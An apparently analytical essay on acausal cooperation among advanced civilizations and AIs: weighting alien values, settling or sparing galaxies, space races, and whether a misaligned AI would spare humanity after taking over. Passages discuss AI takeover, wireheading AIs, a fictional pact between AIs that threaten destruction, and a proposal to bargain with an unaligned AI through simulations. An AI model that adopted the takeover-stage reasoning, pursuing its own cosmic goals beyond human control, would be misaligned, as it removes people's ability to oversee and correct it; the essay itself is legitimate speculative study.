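*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (Buhler 2023) argues that alien values are no harder to study than the spread of alien civilizations, which researchers already model. One commenter replied that a superintelligence would be better at this than humans anyway. It would reason better, but its data might not be much better than ours, since it would have the history of one planet plus whatever it learned from any civilizations it met. It could spend a long time on the question before its first launch, because the delay would put few galaxies out of reach.

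Biological evolution gives an AI a starting point, because nearly all agents either evolved or descend from agents that did. Any animal needs to avoid harm and find food. In social species whose members can remember and recognize one another, evolution can also select for a readiness to return favours and hold grudges. Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many aliens therefore care about the preferences of at least some others.

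It is less clear how closely alien motives would resemble ours. Commenters on *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, a talk by Beren (2026) about whether human values might survive among competing AIs, disagreed about this. One thought that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg from a mouse's. Another replied that our drives help stabilize cooperation, even if evolution could have implemented them in other ways. Both could be right, in which case an AI could predict that aliens cooperate but not what they enjoy. Evolution is probably an even poorer guide to what aliens want for distant galaxies, because such preferences made no difference to their ancestors' survival.

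Participants in a compromise may also differ from the rest of their civilization, and cultural evolution, or how ideas spread and change, might explain how. Oesterheld suggests that ECL appeals to people who like strange philosophical arguments, who think of goals as utility functions, or whose values are so unusual that they depend on cooperation. The evidence for any such pattern is weak. On LessWrong, an online forum where two non-causal decision theories originated, about ten times as many members rejected causal decision theory's answer to Newcomb's problem as accepted it. Members were also unusually liberal and concerned about animals. But the LessWrong results may reflect who joined the site, and among professional philosophers, answers to Newcomb's problem correlate only weakly with other views, at most about 0.15. Early adopters can be unrepresentative in any case, as computer users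 were in 1970.

As Finnveden observes, if some humans hold a universe-wide value, then evolved species sometimes come to hold it. Human values are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Billions of people share one evolutionary history and have influenced one another's cultures, so they are closer to a single observation than to billions. Oesterheld recommends treating human values as candidates and asking whether evolution or culture would tend to produce each one elsewhere.

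Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph developed, sorts human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Aliens might well have all five. But people are loyal to particular groups, obey particular leaders and revere particular things. Even if every civilization values loyalty, an AI can't make something to which they are all loyal. Care and fairness are more promising, although people also disagree about what is fair. For example, a progressive may think unequal wealth is unfair, while a libertarian may think it is unfair to redistribute it.

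The values that matter most to an AI are those of civilizations that end up with resources, and models of how civilizations rise and fall might indicate which civilizations those are. Oesterheld's *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse* starts from the puzzle that we see no aliens even though our galaxy probably has many habitable planets. Perhaps most civilizations fail before they spread through space. If they usually destroy themselves in wars, the survivors will tend to be peaceful. If the main danger is a technology that everyone must handle carefully, the survivors will tend to be cautious and good at coordinating. If most civilizations prefer to stay at home, the ones that expand will be adventurous. Asteroid impacts probably don't favour any particular values. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* makes the more general claim that, other things being equal,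 values that help a civilization expand should be more common among the civilizations that expand most.

Specific goals are hard to infer from such traits. Oesterheld lists both democracy and global authoritarianism among the things that might keep a civilization peaceful, and the two could lead to very different uses of a galaxy. We also don't know which of these dangers, if any, explains why we see no aliens.

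Oesterheld argues that an AI shouldn't give its own values extra weight in a compromise just because it is sure what they are. It doesn't know how common they are, and given the variety of values on Earth, it has little reason to assume they are more common than others. This seems right about the weights, but an AI might still prefer to serve its own values because it knows how to satisfy them. It has to guess at other civilizations' values, so it might use a galaxy's resources trying to satisfy them and get them wrong.

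### Near misses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argues that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one small part can ruin the result. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but never gets bored. It might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. If alien values are equally fragile, an AI working from a rough description of them may produce something its intended beneficiaries consider worthless.

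Suppose that for each unit of value an AI gives up, it can provide a partner with 2 units if it gets the partner's values exactly right, and none if it gets them even slightly wrong. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the partner can expect only 0.6 units for each unit the AI gives up, so the AI should keep its resources even if the two are perfectly correlated.

But the AI doesn't need to help any particular civilization. Oesterheld suggests that the values of evolved agents may fill a compact region with few gaps, so an attempt to serve one civilization's values will serve another's if it misses. In that case, the AI in the example would provide 2 units every time. Even if only 30% of its misses suited another civilization, it would provide 1.02 units on average, just enough to make helping worthwhile.

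If values form small clusters with nothing in between, an AI that guesses them wrong will usually benefit nobody. Human values do seem to cluster. Many people hold the moral views of the Bible and many hold those of the Quran, but few hold a mixture. Oesterheld thinks this is partly an accident of history. Elsewhere in a large universe, the Bible may require fasting during Ramadan, and that combination may be as common there as either religion is here.

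This reply works best when an AI needs to help only one partner at a time, but consensus goods may need hundreds of partners who want the same thing. If a million variants of a value have a few adherents each, almost any variant will please someone, but only a few. The reply also requires that those the AI helps by accident are taking part in the compromise.

Oesterheld also doubts that values are quite as fragile as Yudkowsky claims. He considers a universe of repetitive happiness much better than one full of suffering, although he concedes that this may reflect his own priorities. He adds that Yudkowsky was worried about AIs that don't care what humans want. An AI that has joined a compromise already wants to satisfy its partners but lacks knowledge of their values.

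### Which goods are the safest guesses

Finnveden suggests that more agents may share an aversion to suffering than any one positive ideal. On some views, a future must get many complicated, species-specific things right to be good, while any suffering makes it bad in that respect. An agent's acausal influence on a goal is proportional to the number of agents who share the goal, weighted by their power, times their average correlation with the agent. Suppose 10 times as many agents share its conception of suffering as share its conception of a good future, but their average correlation with it is half as strong. The value of work against suffering then rises by a factor of 10 × 1/2, or 5, relative to work toward that good future.

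These numbers are only an illustration, and Finnveden had thought less about this than about ECL's other implications. In a related case, he guessed that his decisions gave at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who shared his. If the correlation here were only 10% as strong, the factor would be 1 and the advantage would disappear. Agents may also disagree about what counts as suffering, and some want wrongdoers to suffer. Reducing suffering would not use up many galaxies anyway. Outside any inhabited worlds it reaches, an AI will find nobody whose suffering it could relieve, so its main contribution would be to avoid creating minds that suffer.

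**Flourishing minds.** An AI could spend any number of galaxies on flourishing minds, but it would have trouble knowing what counts as flourishing. The psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues asked people how changes such as legalizing marijuana or limiting climate change would affect society in 2050. People reliably supported changes they thought would make others more caring and moral, while expected effects on technology, the economy or crime mattered much less. If aliens judge distant societies the same way, many might value a galaxy full of kind people. Oesterheld treats the finding as tentative, and even humans disagree widely about what is moral. Some want a universe of concentrated pleasure, for example, while others want a variety of civilizations.

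Most agents find knowledge useful, but they can't use a library beyond their cosmic horizon. Such a library matters to them only if they want distant beings to understand the world or want discoveries to exist for their own sake. Agents who want discoveries for their own sake may, like the math maximizers, place no value on duplicates, and an AI can't tell what others have already discovered.

**Diversity.** Many humans want to preserve cultures other than their own, but Oesterheld notes that this preference is usually weak. Few would continue human sacrifice for tradition's sake. An AI might still produce a variety of things because it doesn't know exactly what its partners want. Suppose there are ten versions of a good, each appealing to a different 100 of the 1,000 civilizations. If their values are linear, the AI creates the same total value whether it spends 100 units of resources on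 one version or 10 on each. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount in each region, one version gives 100 civilizations 10 units of value each, for a total of 1,000. Ten versions give all 1,000 civilizations about 3.2 units each, for a total of roughly 3,200.

Finnveden guesses that aliens would prefer access to more space, which is fairly safe to assume because more resources help with almost any goal. But an AI can leave space only to civilizations that can reach it. More distant agents benefit only if they share those civilizations' values. For example, a distant paperclip maximizer would benefit if the AI left space to another paperclip maximizer that could reach it.

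**Avoidance of conflict.** Finnveden also guesses that aliens prefer cooperative neighbours to conflict-prone ones. War destroys resources that either side could have used, and Oesterheld lists it with suffering, premature death and extinction as something almost everyone considers bad. An AI could therefore avoid wars without knowing much about its neighbours' values, although a civilization that expected an easy victory might prefer to fight. Less suffering and less conflict, the goods an AI can be most confident about, would take up little of its territory. Filling galaxies with something for others would require much more speculation about what they value.

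### Whether distant AIs want different things

Many of the AI's potential partners would themselves be AIs. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld expects their values to depend on what their makers wanted and what was technically feasible. If the makers succeeded, their AI has the values of an evolved species, so Finnveden groups such AIs with evolved species. If the makers failed or settled for something workable, the AI may have a simple approximation of their values. Some AIs might also wirehead, which means tampering with their own reward signals. These AIs would care little about what happens elsewhere, so distant partners could do little for them.

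AIs with arbitrary goals would supply no consensus goods. If they ran 700 of the 1,000 civilizations in the common example, the return to the other 300 on a good worth 0.01 would fall from 10 to 3. The loss would be smaller if flawed AIs kept some of their makers' concerns, such as an aversion to suffering. Simplifying their makers' values might even create agreement, since two species with different ideas of a good life could both end up with AIs that maximize pleasure.

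The evolved values that remain influential could also depend on which species keep control of their AI. Oesterheld expects arms races to make AI especially hard to control, so the species that succeed may tend to be peaceful and careful.

Distant AIs may matter less to humans than evolved aliens do, because their minds and circumstances are less like ours and our choices are probably weaker evidence about theirs. Finnveden tentatively concluded that also cooperating with distant misaligned AIs would give humans "not much more" reason to make AIs benefit distant civilizations. But an expansionist AI faces decisions much like those of other AIs that control galaxies, so its choices may correlate more strongly with theirs than with those of species that still govern themselves. Its origin is also evidence about what those AIs want. A misaligned AI knows of at least one civilization that lost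 control, so it should expect misalignment to be more common, and consensus goods to be less widely wanted, than an aligned AI would.

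## Leaving regions of space unsettled

More space is one of the few things an AI can be fairly sure other civilizations want, and it could provide some by not settling every galaxy it can reach. It might do this for four reasons. A neighbour could use the space instead. A civilization that doesn't exist yet could arise there. Distant civilizations might value the emptiness itself. And two AIs that rush for the same territory might use up much of what they are competing for.

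### Space that a neighbour would take

Contested space is space that another civilization would settle if the AI did not. If the AI leaves some of it to a neighbour, that is evidence that distant AIs do the same, and some of those AIs' neighbours share the first AI's values. So the AI gives its neighbours' values the same weight as a random civilization's, about 0.45 on Finnveden's guesses.

If the AI takes a contested galaxy, its neighbour loses it. If the AI gives the neighbour's values a weight of w, taking the galaxy is worth 1 − w to the AI, assuming both would make equally good use of it. A galaxy that nobody else could reach is still worth 1. If neighbours would otherwise take a fraction s of the AI's territory, expansion as a whole keeps 1 − sw of the value it would have if the AI ignored them.

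Finnveden once estimated that aliens could never reach about a third of the space we would reach first, which makes s about 2/3. He used this to ask how much human extinction would matter if aliens settled space in our place. He would be surprised if ECL gave random alien values more than half the weight of our own, so he thinks extinction would lose at least half the value even if aliens were certain to take everything.

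The series of posts beginning with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* estimates that other civilizations would take 84% of humanity's share if humanity never expanded, or 64% on conservative assumptions.

| Weight on a neighbour's values | Value kept if neighbours would take 2/3 | Value kept if neighbours would take 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 96% |
| 0.18 (Finnveden's figure without ECL) | 88% | 85% |
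| 0.33 | 78% | 72% |
| 0.45 (Finnveden's figure with ECL) | 70% | 62% |
| 1 | 33% | 16% |

For an agent with Finnveden's values, ECL reduces the value of expansion from 88% to 70%, or from 85% to 62%, but the AI would still settle everything. Even with a weight of 1, it would only be indifferent about who got the contested galaxies, so it would have no reason to leave them alone.

The estimates of s are uncertain. The 84% and 64% figures assume an agent that considers what its exact copies decide, and so gives more weight to crowded universes, which tend to contain more copies. An agent that ignored its copies would put the share at 50% or less. In an exchange quoted in the introduction to the series, MacAskill said one could reasonably put the probability that aliens would settle our share at 90%, and Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect.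 If Ord is right, s is zero and the AI would have no one to leave space for. An AI could look for signs of alien expansion before it launched, and it could treat galaxies differently depending on who else might reach them.

The discount matters more for where an AI sends its probes first. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) works out where a civilization should concentrate if it wants to beat its rivals. The best targets are about as far away as the typical distance between civilizations. Closer galaxies are few and probably safe from rivals, while more distant ones will probably have owners by the time a probe arrives. An AI that accepted the compromise would have less reason to prioritize these targets, because a galaxy it claims ahead of a neighbour is worth only 0.55 to it.

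### When giving up contested space makes sense

If the AI gives a neighbour's values 0.45 times the weight of its own, it should leave a galaxy to that neighbour when the neighbour would get more than about 2.2 times as much value from it as the AI would.

Such a difference could arise if settlement used up a lot of resources. Probes take few resources, but some AIs might want to bring distant matter together before the expansion of space separates it for good. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that an AI that did this would end up with 35% of the mass in its reachable volume, having used the rest as fuel. If it first settled the whole volume at nearly the speed of light, only 7.7% would remain. If a neighbour could use all of a galaxy's matter where it was, leaving the galaxy to that neighbour would be worth 0.45 to the AI, while hauling the matter home would be worth at most 0.35. This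 applies only to an AI that needs its matter in one place, which an AI that makes paperclips does not.

A neighbour might also have much better uses for the space. But if they are better because they would make a good that everyone wants, the AI could usually make the same good itself. The argument is more relevant to an AI's makers, who may fear that the AI will not share their values. The introduction to the series suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space, which developers could remove once they knew they could correct the systems. A misaligned AI might otherwise fill its region with things its makers considered worthless. In that case, using Finnveden's weight, the makers would gain 30% of the region's potential value by leaving it to neighbours who would take two thirds of it, or 38% if the neighbours would take 84%.

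The case for giving up space is strongest when an AI's values have local diminishing returns. M, which wants only 10 units of its good in each 100-unit region, could leave the other 90 to a neighbour without any loss. It would do so if it gave any positive weight to the neighbour's values. But M would still want its 10 units in every region, so it would share regions with its neighbours instead of staying out of them.

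Human values may be closer to M's than to a paperclip maximizer's. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that we would much prefer one guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred. He adds that giving a superintelligence goals that modest resources can satisfy might be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. Such an AI would be a good neighbour even if its makers had failed to give it the rest of their values. However, the preference for one guaranteed galaxy may reflect what people want for themselves and their descendants, not for the universe as a whole. In that case, it would limit how much space an AI serving them needed, but it wouldn't make the AI care about distant partners.

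### Space for civilizations that do not exist yet

An expansionist AI could also prevent other civilizations from arising. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which spread at a common speed, visibly change the territory they control and stay until another grabby civilization displaces them. No new grabby civilizations appear inside controlled territory. This would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Life could otherwise keep evolving around long-lived stars for a very long time, but if grabby civilizations will soon fill all the space, new civilizations can arise only before that happens. In the model, grabby civilizations already control between a third and a half of the universe at the times when new ones typically appear.

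If existing rivals behave as the model assumes, they will settle most of the space that the AI leaves for these latecomers. Suppose the AI leaves 100 galaxies alone. On the 84% figure, existing rivals settle 84 of them. If new civilizations eventually arise and spread through a tenth of the remaining 16, they get 1.6 galaxies, worth about 0.7 to the AI at a weight of 0.45. To leave them those 1.6 galaxies, the AI gives up 16 that none of its rivals could have reached.

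Intelligence is more likely to evolve where complex life already exists. Finnveden thinks it would be fairly likely to evolve again on Earth if humans died out, because it has increased quickly in recent evolution compared with the time Earth has left. If the chance of this were two in three, the expected share of our space that nobody else would use would fall from a third to about a tenth. At a weight of 0.45, expansion would then keep about 60% of its value. We have no such evidence for most galaxies. There, the AI would have to wait for life to begin and then for intelligence to evolve, which could take billions of years.

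In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sees little reason to rush when each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but over a billion-year wait, losses at that rate would add up to about 18%. The stars would also burn all that time with nobody collecting their light.

An AI that wanted latecomers to have space would do better to settle it, keep others out and hand some of it over to any latecomers who appeared, because an unsettled region is open to whoever gets there next.

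### Empty space as a good

Some distant civilizations might want parts of the universe to stay as they are. If all 1,000 AIs in the common example valued untouched resources at 0.01 per unit, they would be a consensus good. They would also be unusually easy to provide, since the AI wouldn't have to guess what to build.

Forethought sees no value in vast nature preserves and weakly positive value in the personal consumption they would replace. It also lists "nothingness" among the shared goals that could turn out to be bad or worthless. By those standards, a universe of selfish AIs would be better than one in which they all cooperated to preserve the wilderness. But this conclusion depends on Forethought's values, and an AI would also have to count the values of those who disagree.

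Even so, leaving resources alone would have to compete with other uses of them. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 AIs value each untouched unit of resources at 0.01, and all 1,000 value each unit spent on flourishing minds at 0.01. An untouched unit is then worth 3 to the compromise and a unit spent on minds is worth 10, so with linear values, minds would get everything. The 300 AIs would do better if they wanted only a little untouched space in each region. Suppose each of them instead values the first untouched unit in a region of 100 units at 0.1, and any more at nothing. That first unit is then worth 30 to the compromise, so an AI should leave 1% of its region alone and use the rest.

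The values of people who care mainly about preventing suffering give an AI little reason to leave matter unused, because a galaxy of paperclips contains no more suffering than an empty one.

### What a race could waste

Rivals give an AI a reason to hurry that it would not otherwise have, because whoever reaches a galaxy first will probably keep it. Olson (2016) assumes in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that the first to arrive owns the whole galaxy, since self-replicating craft could fill it in less time than they would usually need to travel to the next one.

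Starting early can be an enormous advantage. Olson considers a civilization that starts expanding as soon as it sees a neighbour begin to expand. By then, the neighbour has been expanding for as long as its light took to arrive. If the two are 3 billion light years apart and both expand at half the speed of light, Olson's formula gives the later one about 35% of the volume it would have had without the neighbour. At 90% of the speed of light it gets 6%, and at 99% it gets 0.6%. If it sees two neighbours far enough apart in the sky, and all three civilizations expand fast enough, the neighbours can hem it in on all sides.

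AIs that expect this might spend heavily on getting ahead. As a simple illustration, suppose two AIs compete for 100 units of territory, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of their combined spending. If one spends c and the other spends C, the first gets

100 × c/(c + C) − c

If two competitors contest territory worth 100, each does best by spending 25 when the other spends 25. They split the territory evenly, as they would have if neither had spent anything, but together they have wasted half its value. In the same model, ten competitors would waste 90%.

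A compromise reduces this waste even if nobody agrees on a rule. An AI with a weight of 0.45 on its rival's values gains only 0.55 from each unit of territory it captures, so two such AIs would each spend 13.75 units and waste 27.5 in total. Ten would waste about 50, compared with 90 without the compromise. An AI with linear values therefore has a better reason to hold back to avoid a race than to be generous to its neighbours, because avoiding a race saves resources that would otherwise benefit nobody.

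How many resources a real race would consume depends on what the AIs gain by using more. They gain very little if they use the extra resources to travel faster. The table uses Sandberg's formulas for a probe that launches at a given speed and carries an ideal rocket to stop at its destination. It ignores the expansion of space.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Delay behind a light beam over 1 billion light years | Matter converted to energy at launch, per kilogram of payload |
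|---|---|---|
| 90% | 111 million years | 5.6 kg |
| 99% | 10 million years | 86 kg |
| 99.9% | 1 million years | 955 kg |
| 99.99% | 100,000 years | 9,900 kg |

Each step up in speed takes at least ten times as much energy as the one before and saves about a tenth as much time. The total energy is still tiny. If an AI could convert matter to energy perfectly, as Sandberg assumes, about 0.14% of the Moon's mass would be enough to launch a 500-ton payload toward each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies at 99.99% of the speed of light.

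Other limits would probably apply before the AI ran short of energy. At very high speeds, gas between the stars hits a probe like a proton beam. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, though a long, thin probe could go faster. Dust is also a danger.

Once both rivals have reached the highest practical speed, they can improve their chances of arriving first only by sending more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. This competition could use up any amount of resources. It most resembles the illustration with two AIs, because a rival that sends twice as many probes to a galaxy may double its chance.

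In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes how competition could make such behaviour normal. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems and that colonists' goals vary or can change. After enough generations, the frontier then belongs to whoever spreads fastest. Each colony at the very edge launches many probes over distances so dangerous that, on average, only one survives to found another colony. Colonists who fall behind are in a hurry to leave and have little interest in long projects.

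Most of the universe might still be put to use, since Hanson's model predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the frontier. His selection effect also takes many generations, whereas an AI that fires probes directly at distant galaxies might need only a few. Error-correcting codes could keep its goals from changing along the way. And an AI that wants flourishing minds, or paperclips, can expand as fast as any rival and start making them after the frontier has passed, because instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe's mass.

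Sandberg therefore doubts that fast settlement would waste much by itself. He is more worried about civilizations that spread out with bad ground rules, or none, and can no longer coordinate. He fears that early conflicts could push them to use resources too soon, which could reduce what they get from those resources by a factor of up to 10³⁰. That figure depends on gains from waiting for a colder universe, which Bennett and colleagues dispute. But war would be wasteful either way, especially if a defender destroyed its resources to keep an invader from getting them.

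### A shared boundary

Two AIs could avoid this by following the same boundary rule. Each would expand at a standard speed, send only enough probes to arrive reliably, keep whatever it reached first and stay out of whatever the other reached first. In the illustration with 100 units of territory, each would end up with 50 instead of 25.

In Olson's model, the boundary consists of the points that both civilizations would reach at the same time. If they start together, it is a flat plane halfway between their homes. If one starts earlier, the boundary curves around the later one. A race at equal speeds would produce the same boundary, so an AI that follows the rule doesn't give up any territory it would have won in such a race.

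The rule is hard to establish because the AIs must adopt it before they meet. If both expand at nearly the speed of light, each sees the other coming only shortly before it arrives, when both have already spent resources on the race. An AI also has to build the rule into its probes before they leave, since it may never be able to recall them. Similarly, Hanson (2008) argues that our descendants' behaviour on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An AI could coordinate its own probes by copying itself faithfully, but it would need another way to coordinate with an AI it has never met.

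Correlation could do this, though it would have to be strong. Suppose an AI that races against one that follows the rule gets all 100 units at almost no cost, and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the other AI follows the rule if this one does, and q the chance that it does so if this one races. Following the rule is better when

50p > 100q + 25(1 − q)

This requires p to exceed q by at least 50 percentage points, and by 67 points if p is 1.

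The rule is much easier to keep if a civilization can defend most of its side of the boundary against a rival that cheats, because cheating then gains less. Suppose a lone racer ends up with 60 units and the AI that kept to the rule with 40. A difference of 29 percentage points is then always enough, and Finnveden's guess of one third for relative correlation is slightly above that. *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations* summarizes a talk by Sandberg on things that could prevent war in space, including an advantage for defenders, a willingness to destroy one's own resources, and flat borders between civilizations with nearly equal technology. The threat of mutual destruction does not work at large enough scales, because neither side can destroy all of the other. Neighbours may therefore keep to a boundary for ordinary reasons once they meet, and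 need correlation mainly to avoid wasting resources before then.

The rule does not help civilizations that start late. The late civilization in Olson's example would still have only 6% of the space it could otherwise have had. But if both AIs have linear values, moving the boundary would help one exactly as much as it hurt the other, so the compromise gives the earlier AI no reason to concede more. Even an AI that chose its policy without knowing whether it would be early or late would expect the same total wherever the boundary was. It would, however, make an exception for a latecomer like M, which needs only a little space to get nearly everything it wants.

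### Rules instead of prices

The AI could decide how much space to take by finding and following a rule that most advanced civilizations would accept, instead of comparing what each galaxy is worth to itself and to others. Bostrom thinks a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more very powerful entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Its members might be civilizations spanning galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. They may have norms, as countries and clubs do, and could develop them partly by modeling one another's choices.

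An AI that respected such norms would be what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen. It might be allowed to use only "a certain portion" of the resources it controls for its own purposes. He thinks we would have moral reasons to comply, and also prudential ones, since the host could affect things we care about. He compares us to a traveler who shares a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. The traveler has some reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it.

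A rule that limits the share of resources an AI uses for its own goods is worth following only if the rest goes to something better. In the common example, each of 1,000 AIs keeps 20% of its resources for its own goods. If they all spend the other 80% on a consensus good worth 0.01 per unit to each of them, each AI gets 0.2 + (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.01) = 8.2 units of value per unit of resources it controls, compared with 1 if they all spend everything on their own goods. If they leave the 80% unused and nobody values emptiness, each gets only 0.2. A norm of modesty therefore doesn't have to require leaving space empty, and most civilizations with linear values would have reason to reject one that did.

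An AI that estimates for itself how much weight to give other civilizations' values may find reasons to make that weight small. A simple limit on settlement is harder for the AI to reinterpret in its own favour, and neighbours can check whether the AI is keeping to it.

But an AI would have to know what the limit was. Bostrom acknowledges that we often don't know what cosmic norms require of us, and he doesn't propose a figure. He mentions several ways of dividing influence over the norms, including one vote per civilization, one per joule of free energy, and more votes for those who arrived earlier. An AI that controlled 10% of all the resources held by 1,000 civilizations would have 10% of the votes if they were divided by energy, but only 0.1% if each civilization had one. Bostrom says that we shouldn't just pick the scheme we like best and insist on it. He expects a superintelligence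 to understand the norms better than we do, but it would have no reports from beyond its horizon, so it might still be unable to identify the limit.

Proponents of a view called acausal normalcy think some norms are much easier to guess than others. They expect civilizations to converge on respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, fences, firewalls and national borders, by not crossing them without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Such boundaries physically exist, so agents who have never met can all notice them and expect others to do the same. On a cosmic scale, the norm would require a civilization to get consent before visiting an inhabited planet or sending copies of itself into someone else's territory.

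Merging utility functions into a weighted sum, as Oesterheld proposes, might not remove the need for separate norms. Civilizations would first have to decide whom to merge with, on what terms, and how to deal with anyone who exaggerated their preferences, all of which are questions about boundaries. It is harder to answer the objection that aggressive expanders will control the most resources and therefore have the most say over which norms prevail, although even they have territory that they want others to stay out of.

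The norm seems plausible, but it hardly applies to empty space, because nobody lives there to give or refuse consent. It would support the rule that an AI should stay out of galaxies a neighbour has already settled, and this rule makes racing and fighting less attractive. But the norm would not stop the AI from taking everything unclaimed.

If an AI thinks it may later learn more about what others want, it could claim space without using it up. Bostrom suggests that we might preserve options to use resources until we either hear from the host or know about as much as it does. The AI could settle its galaxies, store starlight that would otherwise be wasted, and decide later what to build. It would lose little by waiting, since the stored energy would remain usable. But it would still have to settle the galaxies first, because otherwise someone else could take them.

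## Sparing living worlds and places where life could arise

An AI that settles a galaxy could leave alone any planet where a young civilization lives, any planet with life but no intelligence, and any lifeless planet where life might still start. Whether it should depends on how many resources this would leave unused, and on whether its partners would prefer that it use them for something else.

### What the AI would give up

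Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and catches less than a billionth of its light. An AI could surround a living planet's star with collectors, leave a gap for the light that falls on the planet, and still get nearly all of the star's output. It would also have to keep the collectors' waste heat from warming the planet.

That might be enough for a world of microbes or animals, but a civilization with telescopes would notice neighbouring stars going dark. If the AI's partners wanted that civilization to develop undisturbed, the AI would have to leave a buffer of untouched stars around it or disguise whatever it built there. The AI would mostly have to give a lifeless planet time, perhaps billions of years, and life might never appear.

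The table shows what the AI would give up in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, assuming that the planets and stars resemble Earth and the Sun and that stars are as close together as in our neighbourhood. Nobody knows how common life is, so the last two columns are only illustrations.

| What the AI leaves alone | Share of the galaxy for one world | Share if one star in a million has such a world | Share if one star in ten does |
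|---|---|---|---|
| The planet and the light that reaches it | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The planet and its star | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001% | 10% |
| All stars within 10 light years | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0015% | Most of the galaxy |
| All stars within 100 light years | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5% | All of it |

The AI would therefore give up little by sparing living worlds if they are rare, or if it spares only the planets and uses their stars. Places where life might start could be far more common. If a tenth of all stars have such a place, an AI that spared those stars as well would give up a tenth of its territory.

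An AI may lose more resources by sparing its home world than by sparing any other living world, because its expansion begins there. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At Ord's figure of three galaxies lost per year, a month's delay would put about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars, out of reach. That is only one part in 80 billion of what the AI could reach, but far more than the single star it would forgo to spare a living planet its probes found later.

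### Makers who were once vulnerable

Nearly every AI has evolved makers somewhere in its past, and an older AI could have destroyed them before they built anything. Some agents elsewhere care what happens to such civilizations, or to living worlds in general, and sparing them takes few resources. An AI whose choices correlate with those of other AIs should therefore spare any such worlds it finds, because doing so is evidence that the others make similar small sacrifices for what it values.

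Scott Alexander wrote an early version of this argument as fiction. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, an AI wakes up 2.3 billion years ago and works out that an older, stronger AI almost certainly exists and will destroy it. It simulates this older AI to negotiate a surrender in advance, and finds that the older AI began with the same fear and plan. They agree that the stronger of any two AIs will protect the weaker one's values where this isn't too inconvenient. For example, both might adopt an average of their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker its own star system.

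The older AI also wants other AIs to spare the biological civilization that would create it, since it can't promote its values if it never exists. The younger AI objects that nonexistent beings have no leverage. The older one replies that, if it does exist, it will destroy any AI that hasn't promised this. It also wants every system with a sentient species, or the potential for one, "kept one hundred percent pristine", with no probes, radio signals or visible construction nearby. In the story, this is why humans have never seen any aliens.

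The fictional pact depends on a detailed simulation and a threat, neither of which ECL needs. Following it would also mean giving up far more resources than sparing a few inhabited planets would, since the pact covers whole star systems that have only the potential for intelligent life.

One reader of the story objected that an AI considering the pact already exists, so nothing it does can cause its makers to have died out. It could therefore make peace with the AIs it meets and conquer any civilization that hasn't built one yet, which would also prevent new competitors. In the story, the older AI anticipates this objection and says it will act as if its choices could determine whether it ever comes into existence. An AI might agree if it followed the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about itself.

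Under ECL, an AI could ignore its own past and spare young civilizations in the hope that distant AIs will spare the makers of other AIs that share its values. But this gives it little reason to spare anyone. Suppose each of the 1,000 AIs in the common example finds one young civilization, in a star system worth 1 unit of resources. If the AI spares the system, the civilization will build an AI with values drawn at random from those of the 1,000. A paperclip maximizer that spares its system gives up 1 unit. If all the others do the same, 1,000 new AIs get a system each, and on average one of them maximizes paperclips. The original maximizer therefore expects to gain exactly what it gave up. If its choice is less than perfectly correlated with the others' choices, it expects a net loss.

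So the argument depends on someone caring about the worlds themselves. According to Finnveden, ECL would make a misaligned AI treat humans well only if some distant agents have universe-wide values that favour preserving civilizations that haven't yet built advanced AI, and prefer this to other uses of the same resources. The AI might then give humans a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing them.

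### Who might care

At least some humans seem to meet this condition. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that, if humanity ends up with an aligned superintelligence and a large part of the universe, it should simulate many worlds where a misaligned AI is about to take over. A simulated AI that then let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years would get ten real planets to use as it liked. One that harmed them would get, at best, a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over a real world couldn't rule out being in such a simulation, so it would have reason to give up one planet for a good chance of ten.

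Matolcsi considers this basically acausal trade, and he says he would put a lot of his resources into it. Even if nobody ever runs the simulations, his offer is evidence about values, because it shows that a human is willing to give up ten planets to save one inhabited planet he will never see.

It is hard to say how common such people are among civilizations that control resources. One commenter on the proposal guessed that evolved life might control half of all resources and that many evolved agents would give up something to save others from extermination. Even if they controlled only a thousandth, the commenter thought, they would probably have enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Redwood Research likewise argues that a tiny fraction of agents could be enough if each devoted a significant share of its resources to this. Bostrom thinks distant powers may care about the welfare of individuals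 in places they don't control. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that his account relies on assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AIs that need better support.

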